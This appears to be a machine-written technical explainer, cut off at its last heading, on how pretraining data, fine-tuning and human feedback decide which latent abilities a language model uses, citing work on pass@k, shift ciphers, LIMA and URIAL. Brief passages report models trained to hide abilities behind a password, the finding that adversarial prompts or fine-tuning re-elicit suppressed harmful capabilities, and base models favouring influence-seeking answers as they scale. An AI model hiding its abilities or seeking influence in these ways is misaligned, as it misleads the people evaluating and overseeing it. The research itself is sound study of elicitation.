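# How Pretraining, Fine-Tuning and Human Feedback Determine Which of a Language Model's Abilities It Routinely Uses

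## What a language model can write and what it usually writes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The same network can continue a sonnet, a tax form or an argument on a forum. Yet the chat assistants that companies build on such networks answer most questions in one recognisable style, mainly because of how developers train them. Each stage of training makes some kinds of text more likely and others less likely, though the right prompt can often still produce the less likely kinds. Someone who has measured only what a model usually writes can therefore be badly wrong about what it can write, and vice versa.

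### Tokens, parameters and sampling

The small pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or single characters. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of predicting the token that follows "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities depend on the passage and on the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. A large model has billions of them. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the network again on the longer passage.

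Since each token depends on everything before it, the probability of a whole reply is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) defines a language model as a distribution over strings, with learnable parameters. Given a prompt, the model defines a conditional distribution over continuations.

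There are different ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" would turn up about 8 times in 100. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

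Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce chosen responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code, instead of from human preferences.

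### Why a perfect predictor may not answer the question

Suppose that when a question such as "What is the capital of France?" appears alone on the web, another question follows it 60% of the time, because the page is a quiz or a worksheet, and an answer follows it 40% of the time (these numbers are invented). A perfect predictor of web text may know the answer, in the limited sense that any answer it gives is Paris. It will still answer in only 40% of samples and write another question in the rest. More pretraining on the same text would not make it answer more often, because 40% is already the correct prediction.

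Pretraining would penalise a more helpful model. It minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that really came next. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted distribution equals the true one. In the invented example, with natural logarithms, the 60/40 predictor has a loss of 0.673. A model that put 95% on answering would have a loss of 1.818, and training would push it back towards 60/40.

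The difference between the two losses, 1.145, is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the log of the ratio between each outcome's probability under P and its probability under Q.

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Here P is the web's 60/40 split and Q is the helpful model's 5/95 split. Swapping them lowers the figure to 0.698. Developers usually use the swapped direction in RLHF, where they penalise the policy (the model in training) for diverging from a reference model, a fixed earlier version of it.

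Real base models have behaved much like the invented one. The examples are old, but developers still use the same training objective. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, might continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a similar example in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), where a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old. He said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that this happened because GPT-3 continued the prompt as though it were text on a random webpage. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that base models commonly repeat the question, add context around it, invent extra questions,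 or answer poorly.

### How a prompt changes the default

If a bare question goes unanswered because it looks like part of a quiz, a user can add text that makes it look like something else. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that a question about which country lies south of Rwanda, followed directly by its answer, may be quite unlikely text, while a script in which one named speaker asks and another replies is much more common. Early chat systems therefore put a hidden prefix before the user's words, describing a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable AI agent and giving a few sample exchanges. In the invented example, such a prefix might raise the chance of an answer from 40% to 95%. The prefix changes the model's output distribution by changing the text it is conditioned on, while the parameters stay the same.

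In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) compared plain prompting with prompting that put "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the added sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and from 25.5% to 66.1% for Google's PaLM 540B. Both models are now outdated, but the result is useful because text-davinci-002 had already been post-trained to follow instructions and still used little of its arithmetic ability without that sentence.

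Their coin-flip task shows that a low score can come from the format of the replies as well as from an ability that the prompt didn't bring out. The model reads which people flipped a coin and which left it alone, and must say whether it is still heads up. Plain prompting scored 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many replies were in a form the scoring could not count. A different phrase for drawing out the final answer raised the score to 53.8%, close to guessing, and the step-by-step sentence raised it to 91.4%. The first change therefore probably fixed the format, and only the second brought out the ability. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the step-by-step sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

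By 2025, asking a model to think step by step helped much less than it once had. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gained only marginally from the request and took 20–80% longer. Training had probably made models do by default what the prompt elicited in 2022.

A model's defaults therefore depend on both the model and what an ordinary prompt contains, and companies write part of that prompt. Most products place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before anything the user types. Jurafsky and Martin give the length of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as 1,700 words. Two products that use the same model with different system prompts can have noticeably different defaults.

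### Absent, latent and used by default

An ability is absent if no prompt and no practical number of attempts will produce it, so someone would have to teach it to the model. It is latent if the model shows it under some prompt, or in a few of many attempts, but rarely on an ordinary prompt. Elicitation is the term researchers use for bringing out a latent ability through prompting, repeated sampling or light further training. A model uses an ability by default if it shows that ability most of the time when the prompt contains no special instructions.

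The boundaries between these categories are matters of degree. Answering the bare question 40% of the time falls somewhere between latent and default. Under greedy decoding, the same model would seem unable to answer, because the most likely continuation is always another question. A tester who takes one greedy sample per question sees only what *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* calls the locally most likely decisions.

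Repeated sampling gives a fuller view, and the standard score for it is pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones:

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

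C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. If the chance of success on one attempt is known to be p, the expression reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the invented predictor, this gives 40% for one attempt, 92% for five and over 99% for ten.

Chen and colleagues applied the score to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They print three of the problems, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the hardest of the three, a user who tries once will almost certainly conclude that Codex cannot solve it, while a user who tries a hundred times has about a 39% chance of seeing it solved.

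Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the right answer among the k samples. When Chen and colleagues took a hundred samples per problem from an improved Codex, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of problems, but picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate also assumes independent draws from the model for the same prompt. Counting the test cases that a single program passes is a different measurement. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss has a pass@10 of 99.9%, so a high score is weak evidence of a latent ability wherever guessing is easy.

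### Telling latent from absent

Donoway and colleagues note that when a model fails every time, a latent ability can look identical to an absent one, because a test records only what the model demonstrated. Fine-tuning can improve performance in both cases, so they distinguish the two by how much information the training has to supply. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies their measure, reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. It also reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. Light fine-tuning is therefore a sensible next test when prompting fails.

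Researchers can also make an ability latent on purpose. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried elicitation methods on them. They also note that people have brought out latent abilities in released models, sometimes long after release. Later elicitation can therefore overturn a finding that a model lacks an ability, but not a finding that it has one.

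Post-training makes a model use some abilities more often and others less often. OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained on human feedback, as a way to ["unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had]. CSET observes that fine-tuning keeps models from expressing harmful capabilities in most circumstances but does not remove them; adversarial prompts and further fine-tuning can make models express them again.

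### What "regions of capacity" can mean

A region of a language model's capacity is most safely understood as a family of continuations, and an idle region as a family whose total probability is low on ordinary prompts. These regions mostly do not correspond to separate parts of the network. Pretraining adjusts all the weights together, most parameters serve many tasks, and no component selects abilities from a list. Many recent models do contain a router that sends each token through only part of the network, but its groupings of tokens need not match anything a person would call an ability.

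*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that each ability has one switch in one place in the model. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. If there were a single switch, a random handful of parameters out of millions or billions would nearly always miss it. The experiment is weaker evidence about where the knowledge itself is stored, which could still be concentrated in one part of the model.

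Researchers can sometimes identify the mechanism behind an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia, a family of small open models, through training at five sizes, with ten random starting points for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly when the network learned a particular attention pattern, in which certain earlier tokens feed into the current prediction. The paper builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size either solve some tasks reliably or fail them entirely, depending on the random start, and that larger models succeed more often. For the abilities that appeared abruptly, "absent" means, fairly concretely, that the network never formed the pattern. However, the largest Pythia model in the study has only 410 million parameters, and it is uncertain how many abilities of far larger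 models have such a clear cause. This is one reason researchers also compare models' internals before and after a round of training.

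## Choosing the pretraining data

The abilities a model forms depend heavily on the text its developers choose for pretraining. Developers gather documents from the web, books and code, discard some, decide how often each kind appears, and sometimes rewrite or label what remains. Reversing these choices later usually means pretraining again. The choices also affect how easily a prompt or later training can bring an ability out. This effect is harder to see, because it can differ a good deal between two base models with almost the same loss.

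### What the loss rewards

For a training text of T tokens, the cross-entropy that pretraining minimises is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; θ)

where x_t is the token at position t and θ stands for the model's parameters. Every token counts equally, so sorting the text into kinds turns the loss into a weighted average:

L(θ) = Σ π_k · L_k(θ)

Here π_k is the share of tokens that belong to kind k, and L_k is the average loss on them. Suppose one kind of text makes up one token in a million. Cutting the loss on it from 5 to 1, a huge improvement, lowers the total loss by 0.000004. Cutting the loss by only 0.000008 on a kind that makes up half the data lowers the total by the same amount.

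Real networks learn rare text late, badly or not at all, whereas a perfect predictor would fit it as well as common text. This is because real networks have limited parameters, train on limited data and use the same weights for everything.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked out what mistakes to expect from a model that has learned a task imperfectly. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one that maximises

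P(input | output) × P(output)

If a task has only one right answer, as decoding a cipher does, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so it shouldn't matter how common the right answer is in English. But a half-trained network gives wrong answers some probability too. Suppose it has partly learned the cipher and rates the right sentence as ten times as good a match as a certain wrong one, but the wrong one is a thousand times as common in ordinary text (these numbers are also invented). The network will then favour the wrong sentence by a hundred to one. It doesn't have to compute the two factors separately for this to happen, only to behave roughly as if it did.

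### Common and rare versions of the same task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. A person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but far fewer examples of a shift of 2 appear online.

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2023 and now history, 100 sentences to decode at each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 got at least half of the sentences right at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and under 3% at each of the other 22. Other pairs of tasks showed similar gaps:

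| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

To check whether sorting backwards is simply harder, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers, for which the web mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. It scored 82% and 80%. For words, the web mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse. Direction made a large difference only where the frequencies differed. One result on shift ciphers fits this pattern less well. GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the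 web sample. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training data may have had a different mix of forum posts and explanations of ciphers than the sample did.

The errors look much as the Bayes argument predicts. Asked to undo a shift of 8, GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent" when the message was "But this time, there may also be another reason". The answer is nearly fluent but unrelated to the message. Even at the familiar shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of odd words in scrambled order.

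The models may still have been able to do the rare versions. The tests used plain prompts and a temperature of zero, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare versions are harder. A year later, the same group tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). On the original pairs, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. The group suspected that the tasks were now too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shift ciphers of 12 and 13 equally well when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but did worse at 12 when the sentence was less likely. Across shift-cipher problems, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the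 least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

Rarity can also make a model use more tokens without making it less accurate. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. Researchers testing newer models for frequency effects should make the task hard enough to produce errors and also count the tokens.

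### Why larger models keep rare tasks

Larger models learn many rare tasks that smaller ones miss, and more data does not always let the smaller ones catch up. In the usual formulas for how loss falls with scale, a small model's loss levels off above a large model's even with unlimited data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what the small model never learns.

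They began with a simplified network that has room for N features and must share them among several regression tasks. Each feature has a utility:

utility = (how often the task appears) × (how much of the task the feature explains)

They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each explain amounts in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features could represent the rare task well, but it keeps only the common task's features because all four have higher utility. A network with room for five also keeps the rare task's first feature, because the common task's next feature has a utility of only 0.04.

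Even a network with spare capacity has to learn a rare task from infrequent examples. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplied the missing examples in one burst, keeping the total number the same. Narrow networks lost what they learned from each burst before the next one, while wide networks kept part of it and built on it. Once a wide network fits the common tasks well, those tasks produce only small updates, which erase little of what it has learned about the rare one.

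They then pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters with the pipeline for OLMo, an open model family, and inserted two artificial tasks, comparing and adding arbitrary tokens, into the text. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions well enough to handle unseen examples. Bunching the comparison examples at wider intervals raised the loss on them, even though their total number stayed the same. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped by chance with the direction needed to learn the inserted task, but in a billion-parameter model the overlap was close to zero.

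The two tasks are invented, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards. Huang and colleagues also think their account complements others, such as the idea that larger models can represent more or learn more from each example. Still, their results suggest that showing a model a task more often may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

Scale doesn't help all rare material equally. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three collections of text and tracked the gaps in loss between kinds of test material as computing power grew a hundredfold. On one collection, loss on humanities questions started 29% above loss on science and technology questions and should end about 3% above it. Some regional varieties of English caught up with American English while others fell further behind, and varieties from regions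 with more English speakers online improved faster. That correlation was strong (0.82 to 0.84), but it rests on only about ten regions.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

How often a fact appears in the pretraining data does not alone determine whether a model can use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using invented people, so that no web page could contain the answers. They generated 100,000 six-sentence biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". Finally, they tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half, for whom the models had seen only biographies.

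With a single biography per person, the models memorised the text, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text. After fine-tuning, they answered questions about the people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly, so they had learned the question format. But they answered only 9.7% of questions about everyone else correctly. Part of that score came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name and which the models got right 33% of the time.

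Restating the facts during pretraining fixed most of this problem. Accuracy rose to 41% with five differently worded biographies per person that kept the sentences in the same order, to 70% with five copies of one biography with the sentences shuffled, and to 96.6% with five biographies that differed in both wording and order.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal activations at successive points in a biography. In the single-biography model, a classifier could name the employer nearly 100% of the time at the position just before the employer appeared, but only 2% of the time at earlier positions. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, something like "born on this date, in this city, studied at this university, therefore worked at Meta". A question supplies only the name, which wasn't enough to retrieve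 the employer. When the model was trained on varied restatements of the biographies, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

This explains why fine-tuning came too late. It taught the models how to answer questions, but pretraining had not stored the link from name to fact. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a range of fine-tuning settings, a model more than five times as large, and up to 1,350 passes over the biographies, but none of these helped much. Forgetting does not explain the failure either, because a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions did only slightly better. The finding is consistent with one half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and later training mainly selects the format. It also indicates that pretraining has to store the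 knowledge in a form that later training can reach.

It also complicates the distinction between latent and absent abilities. The employer's name is in the weights, and the model will produce it if the prompt repeats the biography word for word up to the name. A tester who doesn't have the original text won't get the name through direct questions or fine-tuning, and may conclude that the model never learned it.

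The biographies are much more uniform than real web text, which usually repeats well-known facts in many wordings. The failure is therefore most likely for facts that appear only once or always in the same form, such as an entry in a register. However, Allen-Zhu and Li found that restating the facts about some people, whom they call celebrities, also raised accuracy on people with only one biography. They also cite later work by Jiang and colleagues that found similar results with Llama-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text.

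### Coverage predicts later success better than loss

Developers have traditionally judged a base model by its loss. For later training, a better measure is how often the model can produce a good answer within a practical number of attempts. Repeated sampling can only find answers that appear within those attempts, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can ever take a model beyond the answers it could already produce.

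Two hypothetical models show how loss can mislead. Each problem has one correct answer in the data. Model A gives that answer a probability of 5% on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 90% on four out of five problems and one in a million on the fifth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Solved with one attempt | 5% | 72% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | 99% | 80% |

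Model B has the lower loss and is much better on the first attempt. But a developer who plans to draw many samples per problem, or to train on the successful ones, may do better with Model A, because at least some of its samples succeed on every problem.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a definition. Let D be the distribution of responses in the data and M the model's distribution. The coverage profile at N is the chance that a response drawn from D is one to which the model gives too little probability by a factor of N or more:

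Cov_N = P[ D(response | prompt) / M(response | prompt) ≥ N ]

A lower score is better. At N = 100, Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 0.2, because A's answers are too improbable by a factor of only 20, while a fifth of B's are too improbable by a factor of a million. The KL divergence from D to M averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it, and a good average can hide them. A good coverage profile is provably both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the program draws N responses and keeps the best. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, the best-of-N score equals pass@k with k = N.

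In models trained on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted the success rate better for large N. KL divergence over a whole response grew in proportion to the response's length, but coverage at the end of training did not. In practice, long solutions often don't need the impossibly large number of samples that KL divergence alone would suggest.

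Next-token training still tends to produce good coverage as a by-product. A model that gives a training example N times too little probability incurs at least log N in extra loss on it, so a model that does this on many examples can't have the best overall fit. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters would match the data exactly, which is unrealistic for web text, and the experiments cover only one small synthetic task. Chen, Huang and colleagues are also more cautious about reinforcement learning than about repeated sampling. Coverage is thought to be necessary for reinforcement learning, but the theory is less complete.

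Coverage can't be computed directly for web text, because the true probabilities in D are unknown. A reasonable substitute is the base model's pass@k on problems with checkable answers, measured at large k as well as at k = 1. Matching the data more closely will not help with a task if good answers to it hardly ever occur in the data.

### The developer's choices

The most direct way to influence which abilities a model learns and uses is to change the mixture weights, the share π_k that each kind of text gets. Raising the share of a rare kind increases its utility in Huang and colleagues' sense, and in a small model it may determine whether the corresponding ability forms at all. But the shares must add up to one, so at least one other kind of text gets a smaller share.

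Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, argue for balanced pretraining data. They study a simplified transformer that sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must infer the weights that connect them. During pretraining, it learns a correction for each direction in the input, roughly the inverse of how much the data varied in that direction. In one of their set-ups, half of the directions vary a tenth as much as the rest during pretraining, then slightly more than the rest in the final test. With very long prompts, the pretrained model's estimates for those directions are about eleven times too large, while its other estimates are about right. A balanced mixture avoids such errors, and they conclude that it can give a model latent abilities that post-training then activates. They support this with experiments on GPT-2-style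 networks, but on the same regression task, and they model reinforcement learning as ordinary regression on the final answer. The categories to balance are obvious in their setting, but someone balancing a web corpus first has to decide what counts as a category, for example, whether cipher puzzles are one.

When a model has trouble retrieving facts, rewriting the pages that contain them works better than giving those pages more weight. Repeating an identical page only strengthens recall that depends on its exact wording. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model restate rare but important material in several wordings and orders. The small model doesn't need to know the facts beforehand. They also recommend including questions and answers in pretraining. When they pretrained a model on biographies mixed with questions about half of the people, it answered questions about the other half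 with 86.6% accuracy, with only one biography per person. However, questions made up 80% of the entries in that experiment, far more than in any normal corpus.

Many developers save selected data, such as mathematics, code and worked answers, for a late phase of pretraining. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this might work partly because less ordinary text follows to overwrite what the model has just learned. This is an inference, since they varied the spacing of a task and did not test a final phase. In the biography experiments, training on questions after pretraining could not make badly stored facts retrievable, so a late phase probably has to restate the facts themselves and not just show how to answer questions about them.

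Developers can either remove text they would prefer the model not to write, or keep it and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had a reward model score the training text and trained the language model to predict tokens given the score. The model still learns from insults and buggy code, but as examples of low-scoring text, and when the model is used, the developer asks for high-scoring text. The label works like the hidden prefix of early chat systems, except that the model has learned the label's meaning in training. The method cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, including under prompts designed to provoke it, and kept performance on ordinary tasks. It also satisfied preferences much better than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback.

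*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares this method, conditional training, with other objectives from the same line of work. Conditional training did best overall, with two exceptions. Filtering gave better results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text better resisted attempts to provoke toxic output. Scoring the data takes little compute compared with pretraining, and follow-up work got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of the text. The models tested are now old. The method also leaves the unwanted abilities latent in the model, so anyone who can supply the low-scoring label can ask for them.

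Removing all text on a subject from the pretraining data is meant to make the ability absent instead of latent. The coverage argument supports this, since later training has little to build on if the model gives good answers almost no probability. But the filter has to be thorough, because larger models learn from rarer examples. Leftover examples too few to affect a small model may be enough for a large one, so a filter that succeeds in a small test may fail at full size. The celebrity result also suggests that a fact left in a single document may become retrievable because the model has read varied text about similar things. Removal also takes away legitimate uses of the subject, and it can't stop a user from pasting the missing material into the prompt.

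Developers can also add text about how AI systems behave. Web text contains much fiction and argument about AI, and a base model will draw on it when continuing a passage about an AI assistant. Held and colleagues tested their base models on questions about risky behaviour by AI systems and found that some kinds of answer, including those about gaining influence, became more likely as pretraining scaled up. If frequency works here as it does for ciphers, adding many varied accounts of AI systems that behave well should make it easier for a model to adopt that persona, or consistent character, by default. The experiments on ciphers, biographies and inserted tasks do not test this, and repetition may not affect a pattern of behaviour as it does a fact.

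## Fine-tuning on written examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can train a base model to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Training on a thousand prompts with well-chosen responses can change how a model responds to almost any prompt, including prompts on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers still disagree about whether SFT teaches the model anything beyond a response format.

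### The loss, and why its effects spread

For a prompt x and a chosen response y of n tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}; θ), summed over t = 1, …, n

This is the pretraining loss applied to different text. The model reads the prompt, but developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss because they want the model to respond to questions rather than write them. The response normally ends with a special token that makes the program stop generating text. That token counts towards the loss, so the model also learns to stop after the answer, whereas a base model might continue with another question.

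The invented predictor answers "What is the capital of France?" 40% of the time and otherwise writes another quiz question. Suppose developers fine-tune it on a few thousand answered questions, none of them about France. The same weights help determine whether the model treats any bare question as a quiz item or a request, so training it to answer questions about cooking also makes it more likely to answer questions about geography. If training multiplied the odds of answering by 28.5 everywhere, a 40% chance would become 95%, a 10% chance 76% and a 1% chance 22%. When the model answered the question about France, it would still say Paris. A real network doesn't apply one factor to every prompt, so its responses to prompts unlike the examples may change less. Bad habits in the examples can spread to other prompts in the same way.

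### A thousand examples

The best-known explanation of why so few examples are enough is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named and tested. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (here, post-training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". *LIMA* argues that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

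"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves and took 400 from Stack Exchange forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, so they dropped forum answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

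Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems of the time on 300 new prompts. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These figures include ties, so GPT-4's response was preferred in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

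The tests on unfamiliar kinds of prompt are better evidence for the hypothesis. On 20 prompts with no related training example, LIMA failed 4 times and gave 9 excellent responses, which is not much worse than its results on prompts in general. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its 1,000 examples was one, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned again, the failures fell to 1 in 46 turns and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a network from scratch how to keep track of a conversation, so pretraining had probably supplied most of that ability.

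Refusals generalise less reliably. With 13 examples of declining a harmful request in its fine-tuning data, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user hinted at drugging a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a sedative and began to explain the dosage.

As fine-tuning continued, LIMA's responses got better even though its loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose which version to keep by reading each version's responses to 50 development prompts instead of comparing losses.

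### Which tokens change

LIMA supports the hypothesis indirectly, by showing that little data is enough. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* looks directly at what post-training changes. It has a post-trained model write a response by greedy decoding, then checks where the base model ranks each token of that response, given the same prompt and preceding text.

Across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the post-trained model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The paper calls a position shifted if the chosen token falls outside the base model's top three, and reports that roughly 5–7% of positions shifted in three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Two of the post-trained models had only SFT and the third also had RLHF, but similar tokens shifted in all three.

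Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank" at the start of a reply, "Here" before a list, "However", "cannot", "sorry", and the beginning of "Remember" before a closing reminder. Words that carried the facts mostly did not shift. In a reply about the smallest dog breed, for instance, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. The differences shrank as the response went on. After about five tokens, the post-trained model's choice ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's list.

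These numbers can understate the change from post-training, because at every position the base model sees text that the post-trained model has already written. The base model would pick a different token at 22% of positions. If those differences were evenly spread, a base model writing on its own would depart from the response after four or five tokens on average. They cluster at the start, so it would depart sooner. A single different token can also turn help into a refusal, as when "cannot" replaces "can", or ruin a calculation by changing one digit. The comparison is good evidence that the base model can continue a helpful answer once it has begun, but weaker evidence that post-training changes little.

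The obvious next test is to supply the beginning through the prompt. The same paper does this with a fixed prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total. The sample answers open by engaging with the question, set out numbered points and close with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

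| Base model | Minimal prompt | URIAL prompt | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With plainly written sample answers and no general instructions, Llama-2 7B scored only 3.18, so presentation probably accounts for much of the gain. Even caution was partly latent, since the URIAL prompt raised the same model's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and eight sample exchanges raised it to 4.97. The models were still weak at mathematics and code, which may need fine-tuning, according to the paper.

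### Bringing out long reasoning

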